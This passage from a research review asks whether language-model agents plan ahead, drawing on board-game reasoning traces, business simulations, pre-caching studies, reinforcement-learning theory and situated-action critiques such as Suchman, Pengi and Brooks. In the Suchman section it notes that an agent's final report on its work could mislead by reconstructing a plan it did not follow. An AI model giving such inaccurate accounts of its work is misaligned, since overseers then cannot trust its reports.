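Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested the claim on models that can write at any length. The models played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 whose complete reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 converted each text into a tree of the moves and replies the player had considered, and the researchers checked a sample of the trees against human annotations.

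They then tested which use of the tree best predicted the model's move. A full-tree formula scored the positions at the ends of all the lines and worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best continuation. A myopic formula scored only the position right after the model's own move. The myopic formula predicted better for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. Earlier research on people playing the same game had found the opposite.

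In a further experiment, three models chose their moves again after parts of their reasoning were deleted. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, so the text did affect the decision. Restoring only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

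This is better evidence for greedy choice than the graph experiments, because nobody programmed these models to be greedy. However, a short paragraph that calls a move strong might contain the conclusion of deeper analysis that the researchers had deleted. The game is also small, and the analysis excludes the leading proprietary models because the companies behind them release only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring deep analysis may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable several moves ahead.

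Their results also show that a better step score can provide some of the benefit of lookahead. The models that won more often gave more weight to the opponent's threats when judging a position. An open line of three enemy pieces is a fact about the current board, but it matters only because of the next move, so a player who scores it heavily can respond to the threat without looking ahead.

### Current agents and delayed costs

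Business simulations come closer to the long tasks that Wang and colleagues had in mind. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 frontier models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive too little cut their orders weeks later, so buying less can save money today but cost much more later. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model, $7,749 per quarter, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a scripted expert.

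That looks like short-sightedness, but the agents' notes suggest that part of the problem is that they don't act on what they foresee. Shortages drove customers away in 323 quarters, and the agents wrote down the connection in 69 of them. In only 12 of those 69 did they extend protection to all their customers within three mornings of the note. In 107 of the 136 cases where agents recorded a demand forecast for a product, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. An agent that never considers the future wouldn't write these notes. Models in the board game also produced relevant foresight and then often ignored it.

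The fixed rule beat 13 of the 16 models, which is awkward for Wang and colleagues' theory because the rule simulates no futures and never changes its method. Each morning it orders enough to cover customers' orders and expected sales until the next delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. Its designers put the foresight into the formula. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which a buyer who ignores delayed effects does badly, so the scores are little evidence of how often such effects decide the outcome in real businesses.

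*CEO-Bench* (2026), another business simulation, shortened the simulated period from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. Every model evaluated still finished with less cash than it started with. Fifty days is long enough for delayed costs to matter, so this doesn't refute the greedy account, but it suggests that these agents also struggle with decisions whose results arrive soon.

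## The view that training teaches models to plan

Wang and colleagues' argument against greedy agents is much weaker if an agent's step scores already reflect long-run value. On the view that training teaches models to plan, ordinary training can produce such scores, even though a language model outputs one token at a time. The argument for this view starts with next-token prediction, the first and largest stage of training.

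### Preparing for later tokens

In this stage, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the total error. Nothing in this seems to reward thinking beyond the next token. But a transformer computes a set of internal numbers, called a hidden state, at every token, and it can read the earlier hidden states when it processes later tokens. Its error at token 50 therefore depends partly on what it computed at token 10. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a double sum:

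```
gradient = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j
```

Here *ℓ_j* is the prediction error at position *j*, and *θ_i* stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position *i*. The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at position *i*, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation there to reduce the error at later positions.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why hidden states contain information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later. Suppose a model is reading the request to migrate the shop's database. If it works out at the word "lira" that the old orders will need a value, although this doesn't help predict the next word, it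 is pre-caching. The breadcrumbs explanation applies if it registers that the sentence is about currencies because this helps predict the next word, and the information is also useful later.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by deleting the terms with *j* > *i* from the training signal. A myopic model can still use its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens. The extra error of a myopic model therefore measures pre-caching.

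The first experiment used a task that strongly rewards pre-caching, which means computing something at one position for use at a later one. The model reads a series of random numbers. At each position it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability *p* it must instead give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but can more easily compute each sine as its number arrives and add them up when needed. Ordinary models learned to do this, with an error of at most 0.096, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. Myopic models, whose training did not reward computation for later positions, scored between 0.97 and 1.26. Pre-caching appeared even when *p* was 0.01, which gives each sine about a 90% chance of never being needed.

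Pre-caching mattered much less when Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, from scratch on 64-token passages of ordinary English.

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Cannot read earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Reading earlier hidden states lowered the error by 2.05, and the myopic model kept all but 0.12 of that improvement, so breadcrumbs account for most of it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. They conclude that the larger models prepare for the future in a way that small ones cannot. But they didn't train the Pythia models from scratch, and passages of 64 tokens are too short to test for a plan that spans hundreds of actions.

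Their multiplication experiment shows more clearly what pre-caching can do. They padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave the model free to work on something else. With the padding, the ordinary model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap when they trained tiny models on children's stories. Myopic models had an error of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. The myopic models learned simple syntax about as well, so the ordinary models seem to need pre-caching for something else. In Google's Gemma 2, the internal features that most influenced later predictions often related to code and other formal text.

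But another of their results counts against reading pre-caching as foresight. Researchers can often predict a token several places ahead from a model's current hidden state. If pre-caching made this possible, the features most useful for these predictions should be the ones that mainly affect later tokens. In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found the reverse at every distance they tried, up to about five tokens, which they regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. So a hidden state that predicts later words may simply contain information that was useful for the next one.

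Next-token training can therefore teach a model to compute in advance what it will need later, but this is a small part of planning. The model in the sine task did not compare possible futures or choose between them.

### Rewarding whole trajectories

Reinforcement learning adds something closer to choice, because it judges outputs by their results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward of a complete output. For an agent, the complete output is a trajectory τ with actions *a_t* taken in situations *s_t*, and policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ in the direction

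```
∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]
```

The term ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make action *a_t* more likely. *R*(τ) is the return of the whole run, and it multiplies this term for every action, including the first. If a migration ends with all tests passing, training makes the early backup command more likely, along with every other action in the run, although the backup itself brought no reward when the agent made it.

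The earlier two-action example shows how this makes future rewards shape the agent's current preference. Action A gave a reward of 3 at once and nothing later, whereas B gave 1 at once and 10 a step later. Suppose the agent begins with no preference and chooses each action half the time. A run with B pushes B's probability up with a weight of 11, and a run with A pushes A's up with a weight of only 3. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so B's rises overall. If the policy has one adjustable score per action, the average update raises B's score by 2 units and lowers A's by 2, multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, B's probability rises from 50% to about 60% after one update and continues towards 100% with further updates. The trained agent then picks B immediately, without simulating what follows, because training has already built the later reward of 10 into its preference.

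This way of assigning credit gives useless and even harmful actions in a successful 300-action run the same weight as the decisive one, and only many varied runs can separate them. An agent also can't learn from a consequence that arrives after the run has ended.

Wang et al. treat planning as finding a route through a graph in their theoretical study of reinforcement learning. In Blocksworld, each arrangement of the blocks is a point and each legal move is a link. They prove, for a simplified model, that policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 for a wrong one is the same as supervised training on the correct routes the model itself has generated. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from exploration, which supplies correct routes missing from the original data. This is compatible with Kambhampati and colleagues' suspicion that trained models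 still retrieve plans, but from a better collection.

Wang et al.'s analysis of Q-learning, which estimates long-run value directly, offers better support for the planning view. They rewarded the model for reaching the target and penalised illegal moves. They prove that the model's score for a possible next point then converges to 1 if the move is legal and the target is reachable from there, 0 if only one of these holds, and −1 if neither does. A model that always takes the highest-scoring move will therefore avoid legal moves from which it cannot reach the target, even though it scores only the next step.

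Not every kind of reward produces such scores. When Wang et al. rewarded only the finished route, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero. Policy-gradient training worked with that reward, but without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model eventually produced only one route for each problem, and further training reduced its accuracy on new problems. An agent that knows only one route has no alternative ready if that route is blocked. These experiments used one-layer transformers on a graph of 100 points, a much simpler setting than a commercial model working on a database.

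### Reasoning text as room for search

A model that writes before it acts doesn't need all of this foresight in its parameters. In the three-block puzzle, it could write that stacking B on C would bury A, reject that move, consider unstacking C first, and then choose an action. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its text contains two candidate moves, their results and a comparison. These written states serve the same purpose as a classical planner's memory.

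*Critique-GRPO* (2025) classifies the relevant habits in models' reasoning, including setting subgoals, checking intermediate results, reasoning backwards from the goal, and backtracking (recognising a dead end and trying another approach). *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as backtracking only if it reverses course, not if it merely continues to the next calculation. According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers increases the use of such skills, and researchers associate checking and backtracking particularly with models that write long chains of thought.

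One explanation is that training teaches models to search in text, which *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) connects with models spontaneously writing words such as "wait" in their reasoning. The same paper also reports that models without this training can do as well or better when they get several attempts and need only one correct answer, which is a reason to doubt the explanation. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly help a model reach on its first attempt solutions it could already produce occasionally. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that models that already backtracked could discover new strategies during reinforcement learning, whereas models that didn't backtrack had limited or mixed gains.

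A model with room to search may not use what it finds. In Chen and colleagues' board game, models wrote out deeper lines of play but mostly chose moves as if they hadn't. Searching every sequence is also impractical, since eight options at each of three steps already make 512. A model has to choose which branches to explore, and for that it again relies on step scores learned in training.

### Does each token commit the model?

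Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that the problem lies in producing text token by token. A model feeds each token it emits back into its input and can't delete it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the worry: the model can't undo an early local error, which may spread through the rest of its reasoning. LeCun's version, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives every token a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

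```
P(correct) = (1 − e)^n
```

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how quickly the chance of a correct answer falls as the output gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, it halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, about every 700. Better training slows the decline but never eliminates it.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun states the independence assumption on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong one in a 2024 interview. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the system can return to a correct path. If a system goes wrong with probability 1% at each token and recovers with probability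 10%, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long the output. Under LeCun's formula, its chance of being correct after 1,000 tokens is about 0.004%. Miranda presents the comparison as an experiment to run, so which model better fits real systems remains an open question.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead challenge the idea that every token matters equally. They cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they replace LeCun's formula with

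```
P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

where *k* is the number of key tokens, *e_key* is their error rate and *e_non* is the much lower rate for the rest. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key decisions, each with a 1% error rate, and the other errors are negligible, it comes out right about 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues call this a synthesis of other people's findings, and they haven't fitted it to data. Their account also leaves part of LeCun's worry standing. When a model gets a key token wrong, they expect the following text to be fluent and consistent with the mistake.

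For agents, the more important reply is Kambhampati and colleagues' distinction between thoughts and tool calls, since only tool calls commit the agent to an action. A bad idea in a thought stays in the context and may mislead the model, but the model can reject it in the next sentence. LeCun's objection therefore applies much more strongly to agents that reason little before acting or can't undo their mistakes.

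### Can a trained policy revise its plans?

Wang and colleagues object that planning during a task requires explicit lookahead, a way for predicted results to change the value of earlier choices, and commitment to only one action at a time. They classify even a trained agent that writes out its thinking as fully committed, and argue that an agent that did its planning in training can't revise early commitments during the task.

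That is too strong as a general claim. A policy chooses its next action from everything in the context, including error messages, so a change of course can be part of what the agent has learned. If some training runs go wrong, recover and succeed, the policy gradient makes the recovering actions more likely. The agent can't take back an action it has carried out, but neither can a planner that replans after every step. In their graph experiments, Wang and colleagues forced every method onto a trap as its first move, and all the methods failed, including the one with lookahead.

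Their objection is more convincing for unfamiliar situations. A policy's stored preferences reflect the consequences that were common in training. If a new database has an unusual dependency, those preferences may be wrong, and the agent could discover this only by predicting what its actions would do in that database. An agent that writes out its reasoning can make such predictions, so the dispute is about how well it makes them and whether it acts on them.

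### What the view predicts

If training teaches planning, agents should take preparatory actions that bring no immediate reward, especially if their training tasks rewarded such actions at the end. They should recover from mistakes more often after reinforcement learning on tasks that allow recovery. They should plan less well when consequences arrive later than any did in training. This might help explain why the produce-buying agents in Bansal and colleagues' study neglected customers who would leave weeks later. Written reasoning should matter most when the usual first action is wrong for an unusual reason.

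The view also implies that a model's activations should contain information about later steps when a task requires it. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal about later ones. Rofin and colleagues' result means that such information isn't enough by itself to show planning, since it could be a breadcrumb. Stronger evidence would be an internal signal, like the scores in Wang et al.'s small models, that changes when the goal becomes unreachable and that, when altered, changes what the agent does next.

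## The view that capable action does not need a plan

The views described so far differ on how much language models plan, but they share the assumption that long tasks need foresight, whether it comes from the agent during the task or from training beforehand. In the 1980s, several researchers questioned that assumption. AI programs of the time usually had a planner, which worked out a sequence of actions, and an executive, which carried it out. The critics thought this design was a poor model of ordinary activity, in which they said people mostly decide what to do next from the situation in front of them and a plan is only one of the things they may consult.

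### Plans as resources

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two ways of navigating at sea, a contrast taken from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he has to change the plan before he can respond. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan.

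Suchman doesn't deny that people plan. In the 1987 book version of her work, a canoeist sits above some rapids and works out a route: keep left, pass between two large rocks, then pull hard to the right. Once on the water, the canoeist gets the boat through by responding to the current with whatever skill he or she has. The plan is still useful because it orients the canoeist, according to a sentence quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*.

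Suchman also compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will be able to see the terrain, but the traveller still has to work out which line on the map is the path underfoot. Suchman therefore thinks that saying somebody acted on a plan explains little, and that the hard question is how the person got from the plan to each action.

She argues that plans look more powerful than they are because people either state them before acting, when the plans have to be vague, or reconstruct them afterwards and leave out the improvised parts. People may even discover what they wanted only when they come across it, and then describe their earlier steps as leading there. An agent's final report on its own work could mislead in the same way.

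Suchman's own evidence came from filming people as they used a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers assumed that users act on plans, and that the machine could therefore interpret each action as a step in a plan. But the machine could detect only actions that changed its own state, and Suchman traces users' difficulties to its lack of access to the rest of the situation. Her study shows in detail how one machine misinterpreted its users' actions, but it doesn't measure how often people plan or how well they would do without planning.

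### Directions instead of programs

In *What are plans for?*, the MIT computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman (1988) distinguish two views of plans. In one, a plan is like a computer program, and an executive performs each step exactly, returning control to the planner if it gets into trouble. In the other, a plan is like directions from a friend, which the listener has to interpret.

They give four reasons to doubt the first idea. Searching for a complete plan quickly becomes intractable as the task is described more realistically. Other people and events change the world while the plan is under way. No plan can contain every detail of a real task. And whatever carries out the plan has to work out what its words refer to, which is easy for a block labelled A but harder for a direction like "the first right".

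Agre and Chapman also distinguish contingencies from opportunities. If you are going to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a closed kitchen door is a contingency, and a pen on a desk outside the kitchen is an opportunity. An executive that checks only for failed steps will detect the closed door but miss the pen. They compare this to driving until you hit something before thinking of turning. The aggressive agents that Huang and colleagues studied work in much the same way, replanning only after the environment rejects an action.

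### How Pengi chooses an action

Agre and Chapman (1987) built *Pengi*, a program that plays the video game Pengo, to show that organised behaviour doesn't need such a planner. The player controls a penguin in a field of ice blocks while bees chase it. A kicked block slides in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, and it kills any bee it hits.

Pengi has a visual system that looks for particular arrangements on the screen and a circuit that turns what it finds into a move. The circuit has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs. When a block next to the penguin lines up with a bee and nothing stands between them, Pengi kicks the block. If the block is near but not adjacent, Pengi moves towards it. If no block lines up with a bee, but Pengi could kick one so that it stops against a second block and then lines up, Pengi goes to the first block to kick it.

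A planner would handle this last situation with a four-step plan: go to the left side of the block, kick it to the right, go round to the top, and kick it down at the bee. Pengi may take the same four actions, but for different reasons.

| | Planner and executive | Pengi |
|---|---|---|
| Why it makes the final kick | The kick is step four | The block now lines up with the bee |
| What happens if the bee wanders off | The executive must detect that the plan no longer applies and get a new one | The arrangement is gone, so Pengi reacts to whatever is there |
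| What it retains about the earlier kick | Its place in the sequence | Nothing |

Pengi also refers to things by their role. A planner might name two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35, and each name would always refer to the same bee. Pengi instead has an entry for "the bee I am chasing", which can refer to different bees at different times.

Agre and Chapman complain that critics sometimes misread this to mean that Pengi ignores the future. The arrangement with two blocks matters only because of what will happen after two kicks. Pengi doesn't simulate the kicks, because its designers worked out in advance which arrangements lead to a hit. The first kick therefore prepares for the second, and Pengi makes it without a plan. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in four-in-a-row, stronger models gave more weight to threats already visible on the board.

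Agre and Chapman say little about how well Pengi played. They call its play "pretty decent" and admit that it did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for. The video game, Pengo, also suits their case, because the screen shows everything and the game moves too fast for long thought. They say that many other activities need plans, and that Pengi might need one too if the game became harder.

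Matthew Ginsberg objected that systems like Pengi would not scale. With only 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, there are more than a billion possible situations, and nobody can specify a response to each one. Chapman replies in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that situations share structure that a small circuit can use. For example, one rule about lined-up blocks covers an enormous number of Pengo screens. Another possible answer is that a language model gets its responses from training, so no programmer has to list the situations.

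### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar idea to mobile robots, and his best-known account of it is the 1991 article "Intelligence without Representation". He built a robot's control system in layers, each connecting sensors to movement, instead of passing everything through one central planner. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it head for distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower layers keep running, so a robot whose third layer fails still wanders without hitting things.

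No layer holds a full model of the room. The robot senses an obstacle again each time it matters instead of consulting a stored map that may be out of date. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises the claim as intelligent behaviour not always requiring a detailed internal model of the world. The word "always" matters, because a robot walking round a chair is good evidence only about obstacles in plain view, and the dependency between a database column and a line of checkout code is not in plain view.

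### Are these systems symbolic after all?

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols. They understood the critics to claim that symbol systems cannot explain how people deal with the world, and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They replied that the supposed alternatives are symbol systems too. Pengi's entry for "the bee I am chasing" stands for something outside the program and affects what the program does, which is close to what most people mean by a symbol.

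This is a good reply to anyone who says that Pengi has no representations. It is less effective against Agre and Chapman, because a program can contain symbols without containing a sequence of future actions. They describe Pengi's entries as a new kind of representation, and they say that nobody could doubt that people often make plans.

Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected to Vera and Simon that structures in the brain are not similar in kind to the symbols people write down. The debate was never settled. An article called *Situated cognition* accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their critics' claims, but argues that they missed an important reading of the argument. Language-model agents have both written symbols, such as their to-do lists, and internal activations, which produce their next action and are not obviously symbols.

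### Commitment and the speed of change

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued for plans on different grounds. In Ferreira's summary, Bratman regards an intention, unlike a desire, as a commitment to a course of action. If you decide on Monday to fly to Ankara on Friday, you book a ticket, turn down a Friday lunch in Izmir, and don't reconsider the train every morning. The decision spares you a lot of thinking and lets other people rely on you.

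Bratman's plans can also be incomplete. You may settle on the flight without having decided how to get to the airport. Suchman, too, leaves the details until the moment comes. Bratman and the critics differ more over what an early decision does. For Bratman it settles a question unless something gives you reason to reopen it, whereas Agre and Chapman think that a person using a plan keeps deciding afresh. Christensen and Bicknell support the critics on this point. In a case study of skilled action, they found that intentions can change much more readily under high uncertainty and risk than Bratman's account allows.

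In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published experiments that made the disagreement easier to settle. They used a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent chooses a hole and doesn't reconsider until it has finished its plan, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

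For example, suppose each decision and each step takes one unit of time, and the hole is ten steps away. The bold agent decides once and arrives after 11 units, while the cautious agent decides before every step and needs 20. But if the hole disappears after the second step, the bold agent walks the other eight steps for nothing, whereas the cautious agent notices before its next step. The best policy therefore depends on how long a decision takes and how quickly changes in the world can make it wrong.

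A language-model agent usually spends more time deciding than acting, because each decision requires a call to a large model, while the resulting command may finish almost at once. In a private copy of the shop's database, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the agent can reasonably carry out a long script without stopping to think. In the live database, new orders arrive all the time, so what the agent saw ten steps ago may already be out of date.

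### A program between planning and reacting

Nils Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes a way for an agent to keep pursuing a goal while responding to change. A teleo-reactive program is a ranked list of conditions, each paired with an action. The agent continuously checks the list and performs the action for the first true condition, so its action changes when a different condition becomes the first true one. Nilsson uses three rules to send a robot to a location. If the robot is there, it does nothing; if it is facing the location, it moves; otherwise it turns.

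The programmer writes such a list backwards from the goal. The top condition is the goal, and the action paired with each lower condition should bring about some condition higher up. Nilsson calls a list universal if it has this property and at least one of its conditions is always true. A universal list always reaches its goal if the agent makes no errors in sensing or acting.

One could write the shop's migration like this:

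| Condition, checked from the top | Action |
|---|---|
| The currency column is compulsory and the checkout records a currency | Stop |
| Every order has a currency and the checkout records one | Make the column compulsory |
| The column exists and the checkout records a currency | Fill in missing currencies |
| The column exists | Change the checkout code |
| Always true | Add an optional column |

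At the start, only the last condition is true, so the agent adds the column. That makes the fourth condition true, and the agent works upward through the conditions. If an employee's old script adds an order without a currency just before the agent makes the column compulsory, the second condition becomes false, so the agent fills in the missing currency and continues. Because the agent isn't carrying out a plan, it doesn't have to notice that one has failed.

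The agent that follows this list never looks ahead, but it still changes the checkout before it makes the column compulsory. The improvising agent in the earlier migration failed to do this. The programmer supplied the foresight by ordering the rows, as the designers of the fixed buying rule did in Bansal and colleagues' produce market. This is close to the view that training can store the value of later consequences in a model's preferences, except that here anyone can read the stored knowledge.

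Nilsson's design also lets a program pursue a subgoal and drop it when it is no longer needed. When something blocks the robot's way, his navigation program heads for a point to one side of the obstacle. If the direct path clears, it goes straight to the destination instead. But the programmer has to know which conditions matter. If the shop's month-end reports also depend on the orders table, and no row mentions them, the program will break the reports. Nilsson also recommends the design only where sensing and computing are fast compared with events in the environment, and a large language model may take seconds or minutes to respond.

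### Is a ReAct loop a reactive system?

Few authors have applied this older debate to language-model agents. Ferreira comes closest, in a purely theoretical article that discusses Bratman, Brooks, Suchman, and Agre and Chapman alongside current agents. He concludes that responding continuously to the environment isn't enough for agency, because an agent also has to decide which signals deserve a response and when to do nothing.

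The word "reactive" has two senses, which causes some confusion here. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) describes ReAct agents as "mostly reactive", meaning that they wait for somebody to give them a task. An agent that is reactive in this sense could still plan every step once it had started. In the older sense, which Kaelbling (1987) explains in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, a system is reactive if it responds to changes in its environment. A robot that follows a plan without checking that its actions have worked is not reactive in this sense.

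A ReAct loop is similar to Pengi. The loop chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. No separate executive holds it to a plan, so a failed test or an unexpected file can change what it does next. Coding agents can also read the current state of the work from the files and tests, much as Brooks's robots sense the room again instead of consulting a stored map.

But Pengi's circuit keeps no memory between moves, so it cannot connect the final kick with the one that set it up. A ReAct agent's context normally preserves its earlier thoughts, such as a note to delete a temporary table at the end. These thoughts let a language-model agent connect a later action with an earlier one, but they can also mislead it if they are wrong.

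The agent also learned from people's descriptions of what they do, such as recipes, migration guides, project plans and reports of how somebody solved a problem. By Suchman's account, such documents leave out the improvised part of the work. She didn't write about language models, but her argument implies that a model trained on these documents should write convincing plans and handle particular situations less well. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts should reduce this weakness, since a trajectory contains the error messages and false starts that a guide omits. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book, Suchman says her argument still holds because a written prescription relies on actions that it cannot fully specify.

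A ReAct agent has much poorer access to its surroundings than Pengi, which always has the whole screen in view. The agent sees only what its tools return, and often only when it calls them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents check the state. It used 50 tasks in five domains, each with a hidden PDDL model that decides whether every action is allowed. In one version, a language model had to return a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted through tools, some of which inspected the state while others changed it. An action that changed the state returned only an acknowledgement, and an impossible action ended the run.

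The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could fetch the task description, write the same plan and carry it out without inspecting the state. The tool-call budget allowed for this, and even for an inspection before every step of the shortest plan. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action.

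By Kaelbling's test, these agents were poor reactive systems. They chose again at every step, which takes time, but often without new information, the main reason for choosing again. The result is also a problem for critics of planning, since writing the whole plan first worked much better. These tasks favour plans, though, because nothing changes unless the agent changes it and there is no second chance after an error. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that an agent that commits to its plan would do well in such a world. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is also small and old by 2026 standards, and tools that report more after each action would give the agent some of the information it failed to request.

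### What a to-do list does for an agent

Many coding agents write a to-do list and return to it during the task. If the list works like a program, each item causes the action that carries it out. If it is a resource in Suchman's sense, the agent decides what to do by consulting the list along with the files, the latest error message and the user's request.

Agre gave three people who didn't know his neighbourhood a single sentence of directions to the subway, about three blocks from his flat in Boston. All three found it. The directions mentioned a street that had no sign at the junction, and "the hill", which was clear only because just one hill was visible from there. The directions left out a detour around a fence and a parking lot that walkers could cut across. They worked because people knew how to walk through a city and could look around when they reached each place.

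An item such as "update the checkout code" is similar. It doesn't name the files or explain what to do if a test fails for an unrelated reason. The agent has to find the right code and recognise when the job is done. Bardram (1997) reached a related conclusion in *Plans as Situated Action* when designing a computer system for hospital staff. He argues that plans have an essential role in getting work done, and that people make them in response to particular situations.

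People can also follow directions without carrying them out immediately. Agre and Chapman recorded pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other often didn't turn left at once. She might first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back, or go past the turning to pick up something valuable and then come back. Neither player thought anything had gone wrong. Similarly, an agent that postpones an item on its list to repair a broken test may still be using the list well, which complicates studies that compare stated plans with actions.

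A written list probably matters more to a language-model agent than to a person, who can also remember things without writing them down. If the agent has lost its early context, the list may be the only remaining record of a decision.

Deleting the list halfway through a run would help to show what it does. In the migration, the agent could recover most items by checking whether the column exists in the database and whether the checkout code records a currency. If the list is a resource, losing those items should do little harm. But the database doesn't record the user's request to keep the backup until Friday, so an agent that lost that item might delete the backup too early. If losing the recoverable items did as much harm as losing that one, it would suggest that the agent relied on the list much more heavily, as an executive relies on its program.

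### Where the view predicts success and failure

Critics of planning expect people and machines to do well without plans when the current situation shows what needs doing, familiar skills cover the next step and mistakes are easy to repair. They expect trouble when an early action has consequences that nothing visible indicates.

| Task | What the agent can see while working | Prediction without a plan |
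|---|---|---|
| Repairing code until a set of tests passes | Which tests still fail | Success |
| Finding a product on an unfamiliar website | The available links, and a way back | Success |
| Migrating a private copy of a database | Error messages, with a fresh copy available | Success |
| Migrating a live database with an undocumented dependency | Nothing until something breaks | Failure |
| Buying stock when shortages drive customers away weeks later | The money saved today | Failure |
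| Solving an ordinary Blocksworld puzzle in any number of moves | The position of every block | Success |
| Solving the same puzzle in the fewest moves | The position of every block, but not which order is shortest | Failure on harder puzzles |

The last two rows distinguish this view from the claim that language models only retrieve plans. An agent using the usual Blocksworld recipe, which unstacks everything first, can choose each move from the current position without searching or remembering a similar puzzle. Finding the shortest solution means comparing sequences of moves, which a system like Pengi does not do. If an agent reliably found the shortest solutions to large, unfamiliar puzzles, improvisation would be a poor explanation of its ability.

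Success in the upper rows is weaker evidence, because an agent that planned would succeed there too. Changing something during the run can make those tasks more informative. Suppose another program adds and fills the currency column while the agent is working on the checkout code. An agent that chooses from the present situation should skip those steps, provided it checks whether they have been done. An agent following its earlier plan should try to add the column again and get an error. If it recovers immediately after the error, it has reacted, but only in the way that Agre and Chapman compared to steering after a collision.

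## How reasoning models changed the results on planning problems

GPT-4 solved very few of the renamed Blocksworld puzzles, but it answered without first writing a long chain of thought.

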